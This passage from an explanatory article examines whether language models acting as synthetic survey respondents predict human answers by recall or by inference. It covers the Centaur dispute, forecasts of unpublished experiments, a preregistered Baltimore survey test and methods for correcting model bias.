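Here N is the number of questions, y′ᵢ is the model's answer to question i, yᵢ is the country's answer and qᵢ is the number of options. A model that answers 6 on a ten-point scale when the country's answer is 4 gets 1 − 2/9, or 0.78.

With English prompts, one of the two free-answer formats scored best for 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. The reversed options scored best for three and the original options for two. Kabir and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions are inadequate for judging how well models match a culture. The average scores differ much less than these counts suggest, at 67% for the original options, 66% for the reversed ones, 69% for free answers with a clear stance and 70% for completely free answers.

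Reversing the order of the options moved the scores up or down by 8 points on average, even though it changes neither the question's meaning nor any cue to memory. GPT-4's score when answering as an American fell from 74% to 49%. Switching from the original options to free answers moved the scores by 10 or 11 points, only slightly more than reversing the options did. Much of this movement could be noise, because there were only ten questions per country.

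The free formats also changed some of the questions. One Hofstede item asks people how important it is to them to have pleasant colleagues. In the free version, the model was asked to comment on the claim that this is of utmost importance "for the Germans". That question is about a nation, and models tend to do better when describing a group than when playing one of its members. All three statistically significant correlations between a model's scores on Hofstede's dimensions and a country's came from the free formats, but chance alone could produce about that many among 60 correlations.

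Removing the original answer options did not make the models less accurate, which suggests that they weren't relying on memorised answers tied to those options. But it is little evidence about whether they were recalling social science findings, because a model that has learned how religious Bangladeshis are can use that information in any format.

### Centaur with missing and false instructions

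The best-known dispute about altered instructions concerns Centaur, a model of human behaviour in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Centaur reads the instructions and a participant's session so far, then predicts the next choice. The main measure is the negative log-likelihood:

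NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(choice at step t)

The score is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gave to what the person actually chose, so lower values are better. For people left out of the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised cognitive models 0.56. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the actual choice, and 0.56 to 57%.

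Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on changed experiments. When they replaced the spaceships in an experiment from the training data with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 compared with 0.61 for a cognitive model, where lower is better. When they added a third option to a gambling task with two, it scored 0.42 compared with 0.98. On logic questions based on the American law school admission test, a subject absent from the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. However, if the questions had the five options usual in that test, giving each option the same probability would score log 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

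Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information that a participant would need. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and compared it with the cognitive models:

- With the instructions deleted but the description of each round left in, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- With an instruction to always output the letter J, whatever else the text contained, it again beat them on all four.
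- With everything deleted except the participant's key presses, it beat them on two.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns instead of understanding the tasks. The result with key presses alone is the most convincing, because nobody could tell the task from a row of letters. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use this to predict the next choice without any information about the options. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such choice sequences, and reports that Centaur did worse than cognitive models on some tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

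The false instruction is a weaker test because the transcript that followed it came from a person who had received the real instructions and had often pressed the other key. Anyone predicting that person's next choice should expect the pattern to continue, regardless of the instruction. A fairer test would look only at the first choice, before there is any history, or give the false instruction to people as well.

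Centaur also predicted best with the original prompt in every comparison, so it made some use of the information that Liu and Ding removed. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that a test of four tasks does not refute the broader programme but does shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers did not respond to the magazine's questions.

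Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, removed the human history in another way, by letting Centaur continue from its own choices. In one game, two options pay out 80% and 20% of the time, and these chances swap after 50 rounds. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right in most rounds, but it never switches when it plays the game itself. After the swap, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the better option, and in some runs it stayed with the old one to the end. The original Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting a simulated learner's choices, but when it played, it switched more like that learner.

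Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in a task that requires balancing trying new options against using the best known one. It earned about as much as people did (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that in the same task, unlike people, it didn't adjust to the number of rounds remaining. They also gave Centaur a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, and it made far more errors than people did.

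On some tests, a model that simulates people should make the mistakes people make. For example, it should fail to recall part of a long list of digits, but critics quoted by O'Grady (2025) in *Science* complained that Centaur recalls far too many.

Synthetic respondents can use a similar shortcut when their prompts include a real person's earlier answers. If the person chose "somewhat" nine times in a row, a model can predict the tenth answer without using the question. Researchers can check for this by deleting the questions and keeping the answers, as Liu and Ding did with the key presses.

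### Games that nobody had played

Manning and Horton replaced familiar problems with new ones. They started from a published game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Among 108 students in the original experiment, 62% requested 17 or 18 and 12% requested 19. Without further instructions, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs, so it wasn't reproducing the published results, even if its training data included them.

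They then built groups of agents to match the students' choices. In one group, each agent had an instruction to always pick a certain number, and the mix of agents matched the students' percentages. In another, the instructions described how many steps ahead a person thinks about the opponent's move. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

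P(y) is the share of people who chose y and Q(y) the share of agents who did, so identical distributions score 0.

| Mismatch with people | Original game | Variant with a fixed payment for requests below 20 | Variant with an extra way to win the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Agents that think some steps ahead | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Agents that always pick one number | 0 | worse than GPT-4o alone | worse than GPT-4o alone |

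Like a model that has memorised a survey table, the agents with fixed numbers answer the published question perfectly but fail when it changes. Fitting the agents to a random half of the students and testing them on the other half would not have revealed this, because both halves had played the same game.

For the main test, Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the payments and the rules for the bonus to define their 883,320 games. They had the agents play a random sample before 4,249 people played 1,490 of the games. They compared the agents with each rival method using an average likelihood ratio:

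ratio = exp( (1/n) Σₛ (1/mₛ) Σⱼ log( P(yₛⱼ) / Q(yₛⱼ) ) )

Here yₛⱼ is the choice of person j in game s, P is the probability the agents assigned to that choice, Q is the probability the rival assigned to it, mₛ is the number of people who played game s, and n is the number of games. The ratio was 1.54 against GPT-4o without instructions, 1.48 against a leading behavioural model and 1.38 against standard game theory.

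The ratio was only 1.22 against a baseline that gave every option the same probability. Dividing 1.22 by 1.54 gives 0.79, so GPT-4o without instructions did worse than random guessing. What it had learned about people and games didn't help here until it was given instructions on how people reason. With those instructions, the agents' top option matched the person's choice 24% of the time, compared with roughly 9% for guessing.

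The agents' instructions came from a published theory and the mix of agents came from published data, so the test shows that this knowledge carries over to related games. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company in this field.

Survey researchers could build items in the same way, from interchangeable parts such as who the stranger is, what is at stake and whether anybody is watching. If people answered a random sample of the combinations, the model's accuracy on that sample would be a fair estimate of its accuracy on all of them, including questions nobody had asked before.

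### A design with four cells

When a researcher rewords an item and the model's answer changes, the new wording may no longer trigger recall of a memorised text. But the new item may also measure something else, as with the question about "the Germans", or the model may be reacting to a trivial change, as with the reversed options. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the reworded question may still trigger recall of the original.

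Researchers can separate some of these explanations by testing a model on both published and new questions, with countries either named or disguised. Suppose a researcher chooses 40 published survey questions and writes 40 new ones on the same subjects. People in ten countries answer all 80 in a new survey. The model answers each question as people from each country, once with the country named and once with only a description of its wealth, religion, age structure and political system.

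The Germans' own answers are the standard for both the named and the disguised version, since both versions describe the same people. The researcher also needs volunteers from other countries to guess the Germans' answers from the same prompts the model gets. The volunteers' errors show how much useful information the disguise removed and whether the novel items are harder to guess.

The following errors, in percentage points, are invented to show what each explanation would predict in its pure form:

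| Explanation | Known item, named group | Known item, disguised group | Novel item, named group | Novel item, disguised group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled findings | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Inference from the country's name | 7 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Inference from the description or the person's circumstances | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trouble with unfamiliar questions | 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 |

Recall of a national result needs both the familiar question and the country's name, so only the first cell benefits from it. General notions about Germans need the name but work for novel questions too. The researcher can therefore estimate the contribution of recall from the extra damage that the disguise does to known items:

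R = [e(known, disguised) − e(known, named)] − [e(novel, disguised) − e(novel, named)]

Here e is the error in a cell. R is 10 for recalled findings and 0 in the other three rows. A real model would probably show a mixture, such as errors of 3 with the name and 10 without it on known items, and 7 and 11 on novel ones. The name then reduces the error by 7 points on known items and 4 on novel ones, so R, the difference between these reductions, is 3. If the volunteers' R is also 3, the model's result isn't evidence of anything beyond what these people know.

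R can mislead when the novel items are too hard. If the model is already guessing on them with the country named, the disguise can't make its answers any worse, and R will be high even without recall. The opposite error occurs when a novel item is too similar to a known one. A model that recalls how many Germans trust strangers could use that figure to answer the suitcase question too, which would look like inference from the country's name. The researcher should therefore include some novel items that are close to published ones and some that are not. Asking the model which country each description fits also helps, because the disguise fails if the model can identify the country.

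Low errors in all four cells don't prove that the model is simulating individual people, since it could infer a national average from the description alone. The researcher would also have to compare people within each country, on both new and known items.

The researcher should also repeat every cell with changes that shouldn't affect the answers, such as a reversed scale or a plain paraphrase, and measure how much the errors shift. In Kabir and colleagues' data, reversing the options moved scores by 8 points on average, more than twice the R of 3 in the mixed example. Detecting an R that small would take many items and several wordings of each.

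## Can models predict answers that did not exist when they were trained?

Rewording a question or disguising a country only makes recall harder. Recall of an answer becomes impossible if nobody had given the answer by the time a model's training ended. Researchers use this fact in several designs, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

- Unpublished studies: people had already answered, but the results weren't public by the training cutoff. Some results may still have reached the training data through conference talks, news reports or data files that the researchers overlooked.
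- Answers given after the cutoff: there was nothing to leak when training ended. But a developer's stated cutoff may be imprecise, and a model that searches the web can find later results. The researchers may also know the results already and keep whichever prompt works best.
- Prospective tests: the researchers register the model's predictions before anybody answers, so neither they nor the model can know the results.

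Registering a plan doesn't make a test prospective if the human results already exist, as they did for Niszczota and colleagues' comparison of Americans and Koreans.

In early work, Lehr et al. (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data, as one would expect if it relied on recall.

### Experiments with unpublished results

A much larger study reached a more favourable conclusion. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a typical experiment of this kind, some people read a message and others don't, and the treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical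 Americans together with the messages and questions, then calculated treatment effects from its answers as if they had come from people.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the released predictions in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 effects that the original experimenters had hypothesised. The correlation was also high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so recall of the results can't explain the overall success. An earlier version of the prediction study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported correlations of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, using a slightly different set of experiments.

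GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone. This suggests that GPT-4 and the forecasters made partly different errors.

The correlations were lower in 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy compares many treatments with the same purpose, such as 20 messages that encourage vaccination, so a model can't do well just by predicting larger effects for topics on which opinions are easier to change. This may be why these studies were harder to predict.

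New experiments also resemble old ones. A model that has read how dozens of vaccination messages affected people can use those findings to predict the effect of a new message. Evidence from unpublished studies therefore rules out recall of the particular finding, but the model may still be recalling similar ones.

Repeating the test with newer models is difficult. Hewitt told Stanford University (2025) that these models were trained on more recent studies and that some can search the web. He suggested that researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online.

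### The right order but the wrong size

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation doesn't register this error, but it matters as soon as somebody needs to know how well a treatment works. A measure called skill does register it. It works like R² but allows baselines other than the average, with MSE standing for the mean squared error:

skill = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(baseline)

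For experiments, the obvious baseline is to predict that no treatment has any effect.

Suppose three treatments raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects is 1, but the predictions are off by 1, 2 and 3 points. Predicting zero every time would give errors of the same size, so the model's skill is 0.

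Shao and colleagues report that GPT-4's skill on the 156 hypothesised effects was 0.10. It rose to 0.66 when they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained considerable information about which treatments work better, but real results from other experiments were needed to produce useful estimates of effect size.

The overestimation doesn't apply to every effect. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) calculates from the same archive that GPT-4's predicted effect was larger than the human one in only 52.9% of cases, with an uncertainty range that includes 50%. One likely reason is that chance inflates many tiny effects in the human data, so even an exaggerated prediction can be smaller than the reported effect.

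Shao and colleagues also show how a common test of agreement can reward a model that predicts nothing. In an equivalence test, a prediction passes if the data show that it lies within a margin δ of the human effect. A prediction of zero passes if

|b| + 1.645 · SE < δ

where b is the effect measured in people and SE is its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If b is 0.05 standard deviations, SE is 0.04 and δ is 0.20, the left side is about 0.12, so a prediction of no effect passes.

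With that margin, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 effects, while a constant prediction of zero passed on 72. However, GPT-4 passed on 16 effects where zero failed. A model that ignored the treatments but had the same random variation in its predictions would be expected to do this only 1.58 times. These 16 passes, rather than the overall pass rate, are the evidence that GPT-4's answers depended on what the simulated participants had read.

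Newer models don't necessarily exaggerate experimental effects. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play participants in two published experiments that told people how many of their compatriots support action on climate change. Reading the figure changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but changed Sonnet's by only 0.065. Sonnet had recognised one of the experiments in all 20 attempts, so a model can evidently know of a study and still not reproduce its effect when it answers as a participant.

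Sometimes the human data are too imprecise to show whether a simulation is accurate. Shao and colleagues also examined an experiment on group discussions facilitated by a language model, in which the human effect was 2.9 facts. The standard error was so large that no independent simulation, however accurate, could be shown to differ from that effect by less than 1.33 facts.

### Predicting as an observer

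Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, instead asked models as recent as GPT-6 Astra to forecast treatment effects from the experimenters' registered plans. The experiments' findings first became public in 2026, and the models could not search the web. Vivalt converted the forecasts into standard deviations.

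After excluding forecasts that didn't clearly match a reported result, Vivalt had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. All six models can be compared on the 21 papers that came out from May onwards:

| Method | Mean squared error | Skill compared with predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.0400 | 0 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.25 |
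| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.47 |

Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the experiments. On the papers with known standard errors, subtracting this part leaves GPT-6 Astra with an error of 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for predicting zero.

To guard against recall, Vivalt searched for earlier reports of each experiment and excluded papers with any public findings before the relevant date. She also let the models flag results they recalled. They flagged none from the papers she kept but some from the papers she had excluded, which suggests that the screening worked. However, the results were already public when she selected the papers, so this is not a prospective test.

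The plans may have contained part of the answer. Some included results from pilot studies, and forecasts tended to be more accurate for longer plans. A model that uses an experimenter's pilot results is neither recalling the answer from training nor working out how people will react.

The forecasts were nearly the right size. In the papers from May onwards, an increase of 1 in GPT-6 Astra's forecast went with an increase of about 0.86 in the reported effect. For GPT-4's simulated participants, it would be about half. Predicting as an observer may explain some of this improvement, since an observer can take into account that most treatments have small effects. But the models and experiments also differed, so we can't tell how much the role contributed. The improvement is consistent with the findings of Doudkin and of Wedgwood and colleagues, whose models were usually more accurate when asked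 about a population than when playing its members.

An observer's forecast is also further from simulation. A model that has learned from the research literature that most treatments have small effects could use that general knowledge to forecast new experiments well without representing any participant.

### When is a study really unseen?

Fine-tuning on human answers can improve predictions for studies outside the fine-tuning data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report that their best model, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, produced answers 36% closer to the human distributions for studies entirely left out of the fine-tuning data.

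"Unseen" here means absent from the fine-tuning data. The experiments' data were openly available, so Qwen's pre-training data could have included descriptions of some of the studies. Fine-tuning might then have improved how it used findings it had already learned.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that models succeed by recalling published results. In its tests on real trials of behavioural interventions, the two most striking successes were GPT-4o's reproduction of a published Swedish estimate and Qwen3 32B's complete agreement with a trial in Ghana. Each model might have been trained on the paper that reported the result it matched. OLMo 2's training data are public and contain the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one, so OLMo 2 could not have recalled the Ghanaian paper. Its simulated participants brought no detectable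 gain in that trial. This doesn't prove that recall produced the other models' successes, because the human trials were too imprecise to distinguish a weakened effect from a correct one.

### The Baltimore survey

The strongest test so far with an ordinary survey is *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026). Bafna, MacComas and colleagues used the Baltimore Area Survey, which interviews a new sample of city and county residents every year. They created a synthetic respondent for each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey. Each prompt contained one person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered the questions planned for 2026 as that person.

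The researchers registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, before interviewers collected answers from 1,161 residents. The main test covered 22 questions. To compare questions with different scales, Bafna and colleagues converted each average to a number from 0 to 1:

normalised mean = (mean − 1) / (number of options − 1)

For example, an average of 3.2 on a five-point scale becomes 0.55. They then ranked the 22 questions by average answer, by variance and by the difference between two groups, and compared each predicted ranking with the real one.

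They made two baselines from the 2025 human answers. One used the old question worded most like the new one, and the other used the average of all old questions in the same part of the survey. They also randomly split the 2026 respondents in half and compared the two halves' rankings. All the numbers below are rank correlations.

| Questions ranked by | GPT-4.1 | Most similar 2025 question | Average of related 2025 questions | Two halves of the 2026 sample |
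|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| City compared with county | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Black compared with White | 0.68 | 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Conservative compared with liberal | 0.08 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.35 |
| Full-time employed compared with unemployed | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

GPT-4.1 passed the registered thresholds for the average answers and for the differences by place, race and employment. It missed the thresholds for variance and for differences by political ideology. The figures are uncertain because there were only 22 questions, and the 95% interval for the average answers runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

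At first sight, GPT-4.1 predicted the employment differences as well as the survey itself could, because its correlation of 0.57 matches the 0.55 between the two halves. But each half contains a lot of chance variation, which a good prediction would not have. Bafna and colleagues give a formula for the correlation that a noise-free prediction would reach with the full sample, where r is the correlation between the halves:

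ceiling = √( 2r / (1 + r) )

This formula gives about 0.84 for employment, which left considerable room for improvement, and 0.72 for ideology. Bafna and colleagues partly attribute the failure on ideology to the small differences between conservatives and liberals on these local questions, but the formula suggests that a better prediction was possible.

A programming error in the code behind the registered predictions discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. Bafna and colleagues later counted these answers, without generating new ones or using any data from 2026. With the predictions as registered, the correlation is 0.62 for the averages and 0.36 for ideology. For employment it is 0.43, which misses the threshold. The correction seems legitimate, but the registered predictions have the advantage that nobody could have influenced them after seeing the answers.

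Of the 22 questions, nine had never appeared in the survey in any form, three had appeared with different answer options, and ten had been asked in 2024. Recall of the 2024 results could have helped with those ten, but the correlation for average answers rose to 0.80 without them. The correlation for city and county also rose, to 0.92, while the one for race fell to 0.58.

### What did GPT-4.1 get right?

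The two baselines for average answers are easy to beat. For example, the wording comparison paired the questions on walking, cycling, driving and public transport with an old question about attendance at religious services, and a question about where people would like to live in three years with one about their gender. Beating such predictions shows that GPT-4.1 captured the meaning of the questions better than a program that counts shared words.

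Some of the ranking may have been obvious. Many Americans could have guessed that most people in Baltimore almost never cycle and rarely have trouble getting to medical appointments. Guesses from people who have never seen the survey would be a good further baseline. Asking GPT-4.1 directly for the average answers would also help, because it would show whether simulating 1,271 people improved the predictions.

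The model had one advantage over ordinary statistics because a language model can connect a question it has never seen with details in a profile about someone's car, home or street. A regression needs answers to a question before it can learn to predict them, and the new questions had none.

GPT-4.1 was better at predicting the direction of group differences than their size. It correctly predicted which group would give the higher answer on 86% of the questions for both place and race, and on 71% for employment. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the difference alone, the correlation fell to 0.48 for place, −0.05 for race and 0.07 for employment.

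The predicted differences were often too large. Averaged over the reported questions, the predicted gap between full-time employees and the unemployed was 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 in people. This is partly because the simulated answers varied too little, as they did with GPT-4's simulated Americans and Koreans. The mean variance was 0.06 for the simulated respondents and 0.10 for people.

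GPT-4.1's answers also bunched together. It predicted that 85% of people would say they walked a few times a week, but only 16% said so. Only two of the 22 simulated distributions were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones. Fine-tuning on earlier Baltimore answers raised the rank correlation for variance to 0.43 or 0.44, but didn't improve the ranking of the averages.

Some errors are hard to explain if the model is simulating individual people. The survey asked which of 11 neighbourhoods respondents knew nothing about. GPT-4.1 predicted that 4% would say this about Homeland, while 56% of real residents did. The model's information about Homeland apparently carried over to its synthetic respondents. Bafna and colleagues point out that Pew Research Center found the same excess knowledge on factual questions.

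### Why last year's answers are a necessary comparison

Although a prospective test rules out memory of the new answers, a model can still draw on old answers to the same questions, and for many questions these predict the new answers very well. The Baltimore survey included the same 44 questions in 2025 and 2026. Ranking them by their 2025 averages reproduced the 2026 ranking with a correlation of 0.98. A model's score of 0.95 on these questions, though high, would be worse than the result of reusing the 2025 averages.

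Bafna and colleagues observed such copying directly. They had also registered predictions for six questions about transport problems, which turned out to have the same wording as questions in 2025. The prompts contained each person's earlier answers, and every synthetic respondent with a valid earlier answer repeated it. Since the averages moved by no more than 0.03 in a year, the copied answers gave almost exactly the right averages. Including these six questions would have raised the correlation for average answers from 0.71 to 0.86, even though the model had only copied earlier answers to them.

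Repeating earlier answers gave a poor prediction for one of the 22 main questions, which asked whether people had opened any windows in the past 24 hours. The 2025 survey had also asked this, and again every synthetic respondent repeated its earlier answer. The model therefore predicted that 64% had opened a window, but in 2026 only 37.5% had. A real resident's answer depends on the day, including its weather, which an answer copied from the previous year doesn't reflect.

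The skill formula can use last year's result as its baseline. A model that repeats that result then has a skill of 0, however accurate it is. For example, worry about paying for food fell from 0.35 to 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale between the two Baltimore surveys. A model that predicted 0.35 again would have a skill of 0, although its error of 0.12 might look acceptable on its own. A model that predicted 0.29 would have half that error, 0.06, and a skill of 1 − 0.06²/0.12² = 0.75.

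Researchers can also check the changes across many questions:

r = correlation( prediction − last year, this year − last year )

A copying model predicts no changes, so it can't achieve a positive correlation here. Questions on which opinion has moved are the most informative.

This comparison is especially important for tests that repeat old questions after a training cutoff. If the prompt includes a person's survey history, the model can copy old answers without recalling anything from training. According to Bafna and colleagues, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used post-cutoff answers to repeated questions.

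This problem affects experiments less. If a model only remembered how many Americans support vaccination, it would give the same percentage whether or not people had read a message, and the predicted treatment effect would be zero. The predictions for unpublished experiments are therefore better evidence against simple recall of survey results than accurate predictions of stable opinions.

Manning and Horton made an even stricter comparison by testing their agents against published human results. On a small set of additional new games, they found that the agents predicted people's moves better than the most relevant of those results did, so copying the closest known result would have been less accurate.

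### Predicting a group without simulating its members

A model that predicts new answers better than last year's answers do may still be relying on group-level inference. For example, GPT-4.1 could use general information about Baltimore to predict that vacant lots bother city residents more than county residents, without representing any particular resident.

A smaller test of new personality questions has the same limitation. Monsa, Zohar and Arzy had GPT-4 write one questionnaire from a psychiatric manual and another from an astrology textbook, then estimate the average answer to each item before 600 people responded. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, the estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric items and 0.85 for the astrological ones. People tend to agree with statements that describe them favourably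 and reject ones that describe serious problems, so a model could predict much of this pattern from each item's tone.

GPT-4 also estimated how strongly pairs of items would be related, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.69. Ma and Powell, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, used statements on more varied subjects and found that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations between people's attitudes in a new dataset. As with the simulated Lithuanian employees, these correlations don't show that a model represents individuals.

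The Baltimore survey couldn't test predictions for individuals, because it interviewed different people in 2026. A stricter version would register a prediction for each original respondent, then ask the same people new questions. The researchers could then swap the detailed profiles of people with the same age, sex, race, education and neighbourhood. If the predictions were just as accurate after the swap, the model would have been using only what these people had in common. If accuracy fell, the personal details would have helped, though the researchers would still have to check that the model hadn't just repeated earlier answers to similar questions.

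## For which purposes can synthetic respondents be trusted?

How much harm recall does depends on what the answers are for. A researcher who wants to know how neighbours differ needs a model that captures individual residents, but someone who needs only a rough national figure may not mind if the model simply recalls it.

### Known averages and draft questions

Recall helps most when the researcher wants an already published figure, such as the share of Germans who trust strangers, but a synthetic sample is an indirect way to get it. Doudkin and Grief-Albert and colleagues mostly got better percentages by asking models for them directly. The survey's website gives the figure along with its date, the question wording and the number of respondents.

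Recall does no harm when researchers use synthetic respondents to find faults in a draft questionnaire. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) released a task force report on AI in survey research in May 2026. According to Ricottone's notes on it, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, the report considers this use among others, and such testing can reveal broken skip patterns, where an answer leads to the wrong next question. For example, if a questionnaire asks childless people about their children's school, testing it with a model will still expose the error, even if the model was trained on every published survey.

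Using predicted answers to choose between draft questions is riskier. In the Baltimore test, GPT-4.1 predicted how much people disagreed much less accurately than it predicted their average answers, so it would be a poor guide to which questions divide people. Long, clumsy questions can also tire or confuse people but not models, so a few human volunteers should still try the draft.

### Screening products and hypotheses

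The strongest case for commercial use comes from Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They all work for Colgate-Palmolive or the consultancy PyMC Labs, so they have an interest in the result. They used 57 company surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a hypothetical personal care product.

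When GPT-4o had to give a number, it nearly always chose 3, whereas people mostly chose 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues therefore had it answer in a sentence or two. They calculated how similar this text was to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and turned the similarities into probabilities. To judge the ranking of the products, they used

attainment = average correlation(synthetic, human) / average correlation(human, human)

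where the lower correlation compares two random halves of each survey's participants. GPT-4o reached 90%. In a separate comparison, the method reached 88%, and a statistical model trained on half of the surveys reached 65%.

The language model probably did not recall the results, because the products were hypothetical and Maier and colleagues do not describe the surveys as public. They think the method works because people discuss products such as toothpaste at length in forums and reviews, and they expect it to fail on subjects with little such text. If they are right, the model is making group-level inferences. The 90% is probably too high, because they adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys. The statistical model was also a weak comparison, since it used only demographics and broad features such as the price tier. Predictions from the company's own product managers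 would have been a harder test.

A realistic distribution of answers doesn't show that synthetic respondents can be trusted to compare products. Without demographic profiles, Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were distributed more like people's, but its attainment fell from 92% to 50%. Its ratings were about as favourable as people's overall but no longer distinguished good products from bad ones.

Maier and colleagues suggest screening ideas with synthetic consumers and testing the most promising ones on people. The second test can catch bad ideas that pass the screen, but good ideas that the screen rejects are never tested on people. Synthetic respondents are less useful for finding distinct groups of customers, because their answers often lack the variety this requires. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM* cautions that prompts can add only the kinds of variety the researcher has thought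 of in advance.

Scientific hypotheses are harder to screen because most of them are wrong and the true effects tend to be small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites an attempt to repeat 156 published studies with language models. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

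If one model had both of these rates, and 10 of a researcher's 100 hypotheses were true, it would approve 8 of the true ones and 75 of the 90 false ones. About 10% of the 83 approved hypotheses would be true, about the same share as before the screening. Part of the problem is that synthetic respondents cost almost nothing, so a researcher can generate thousands of them, and in a sample that large even a tiny bias in the model becomes statistically significant. Ranking hypotheses by the size of the predicted effect is more promising, given how well GPT-4 ordered the effects of unpublished experiments.

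Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and some well-known findings have failed to replicate. If a model recalls this literature, its answers may support a hypothesis because the hypothesis resembles a famous finding that was wrong.

Many researchers who favour synthetic respondents want them only for the early, exploratory stage of research. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) compares a model to Homo economicus, the rational person of economic theory, because economists can explore how either would behave in various situations. *Using large language models to generate silicon samples* (Sarstedt, 2024) assesses pretests and pilot studies separately from main studies. Hullman and colleagues also accept simulation for exploring ideas, but not as a substitute for people when confirming them.

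### Estimating a population figure

Ludwig and colleagues treat the use of simulated subjects as an estimation problem, in which the researcher wants to know what a human survey would show without paying for a full one. Substituting the model's answers for human ones is safe for every purpose only if the model makes no errors. Even small errors can distort the results if they are related to what the researcher is studying. If a model makes conservatives slightly too stingy and liberals slightly too generous, it can get the average donation right but the difference between the groups wrong.

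Their remedy is to measure the errors on a small validation sample of real answers and subtract them. For an average, this gives

corrected average = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ( yᵢ − f(xᵢ) )

The first part is the average answer of N synthetic respondents. The second is the average error, yᵢ − f(xᵢ), over the n people in the validation sample, where yᵢ is person i's answer and f(xᵢ) is the model's answer when simulating that person.

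Suppose a city wants to know what share of residents support a new tram line. A language model simulates 5,000 residents, of whom 62% are in favour. The city also asks 200 real residents, chosen at random, and 48% say yes. When the model answers as these same 200 people, 60% of its answers are yes. It therefore overestimates their support by 60 − 48 = 12 points, so the corrected figure for the city is 62 − 12 = 50%.

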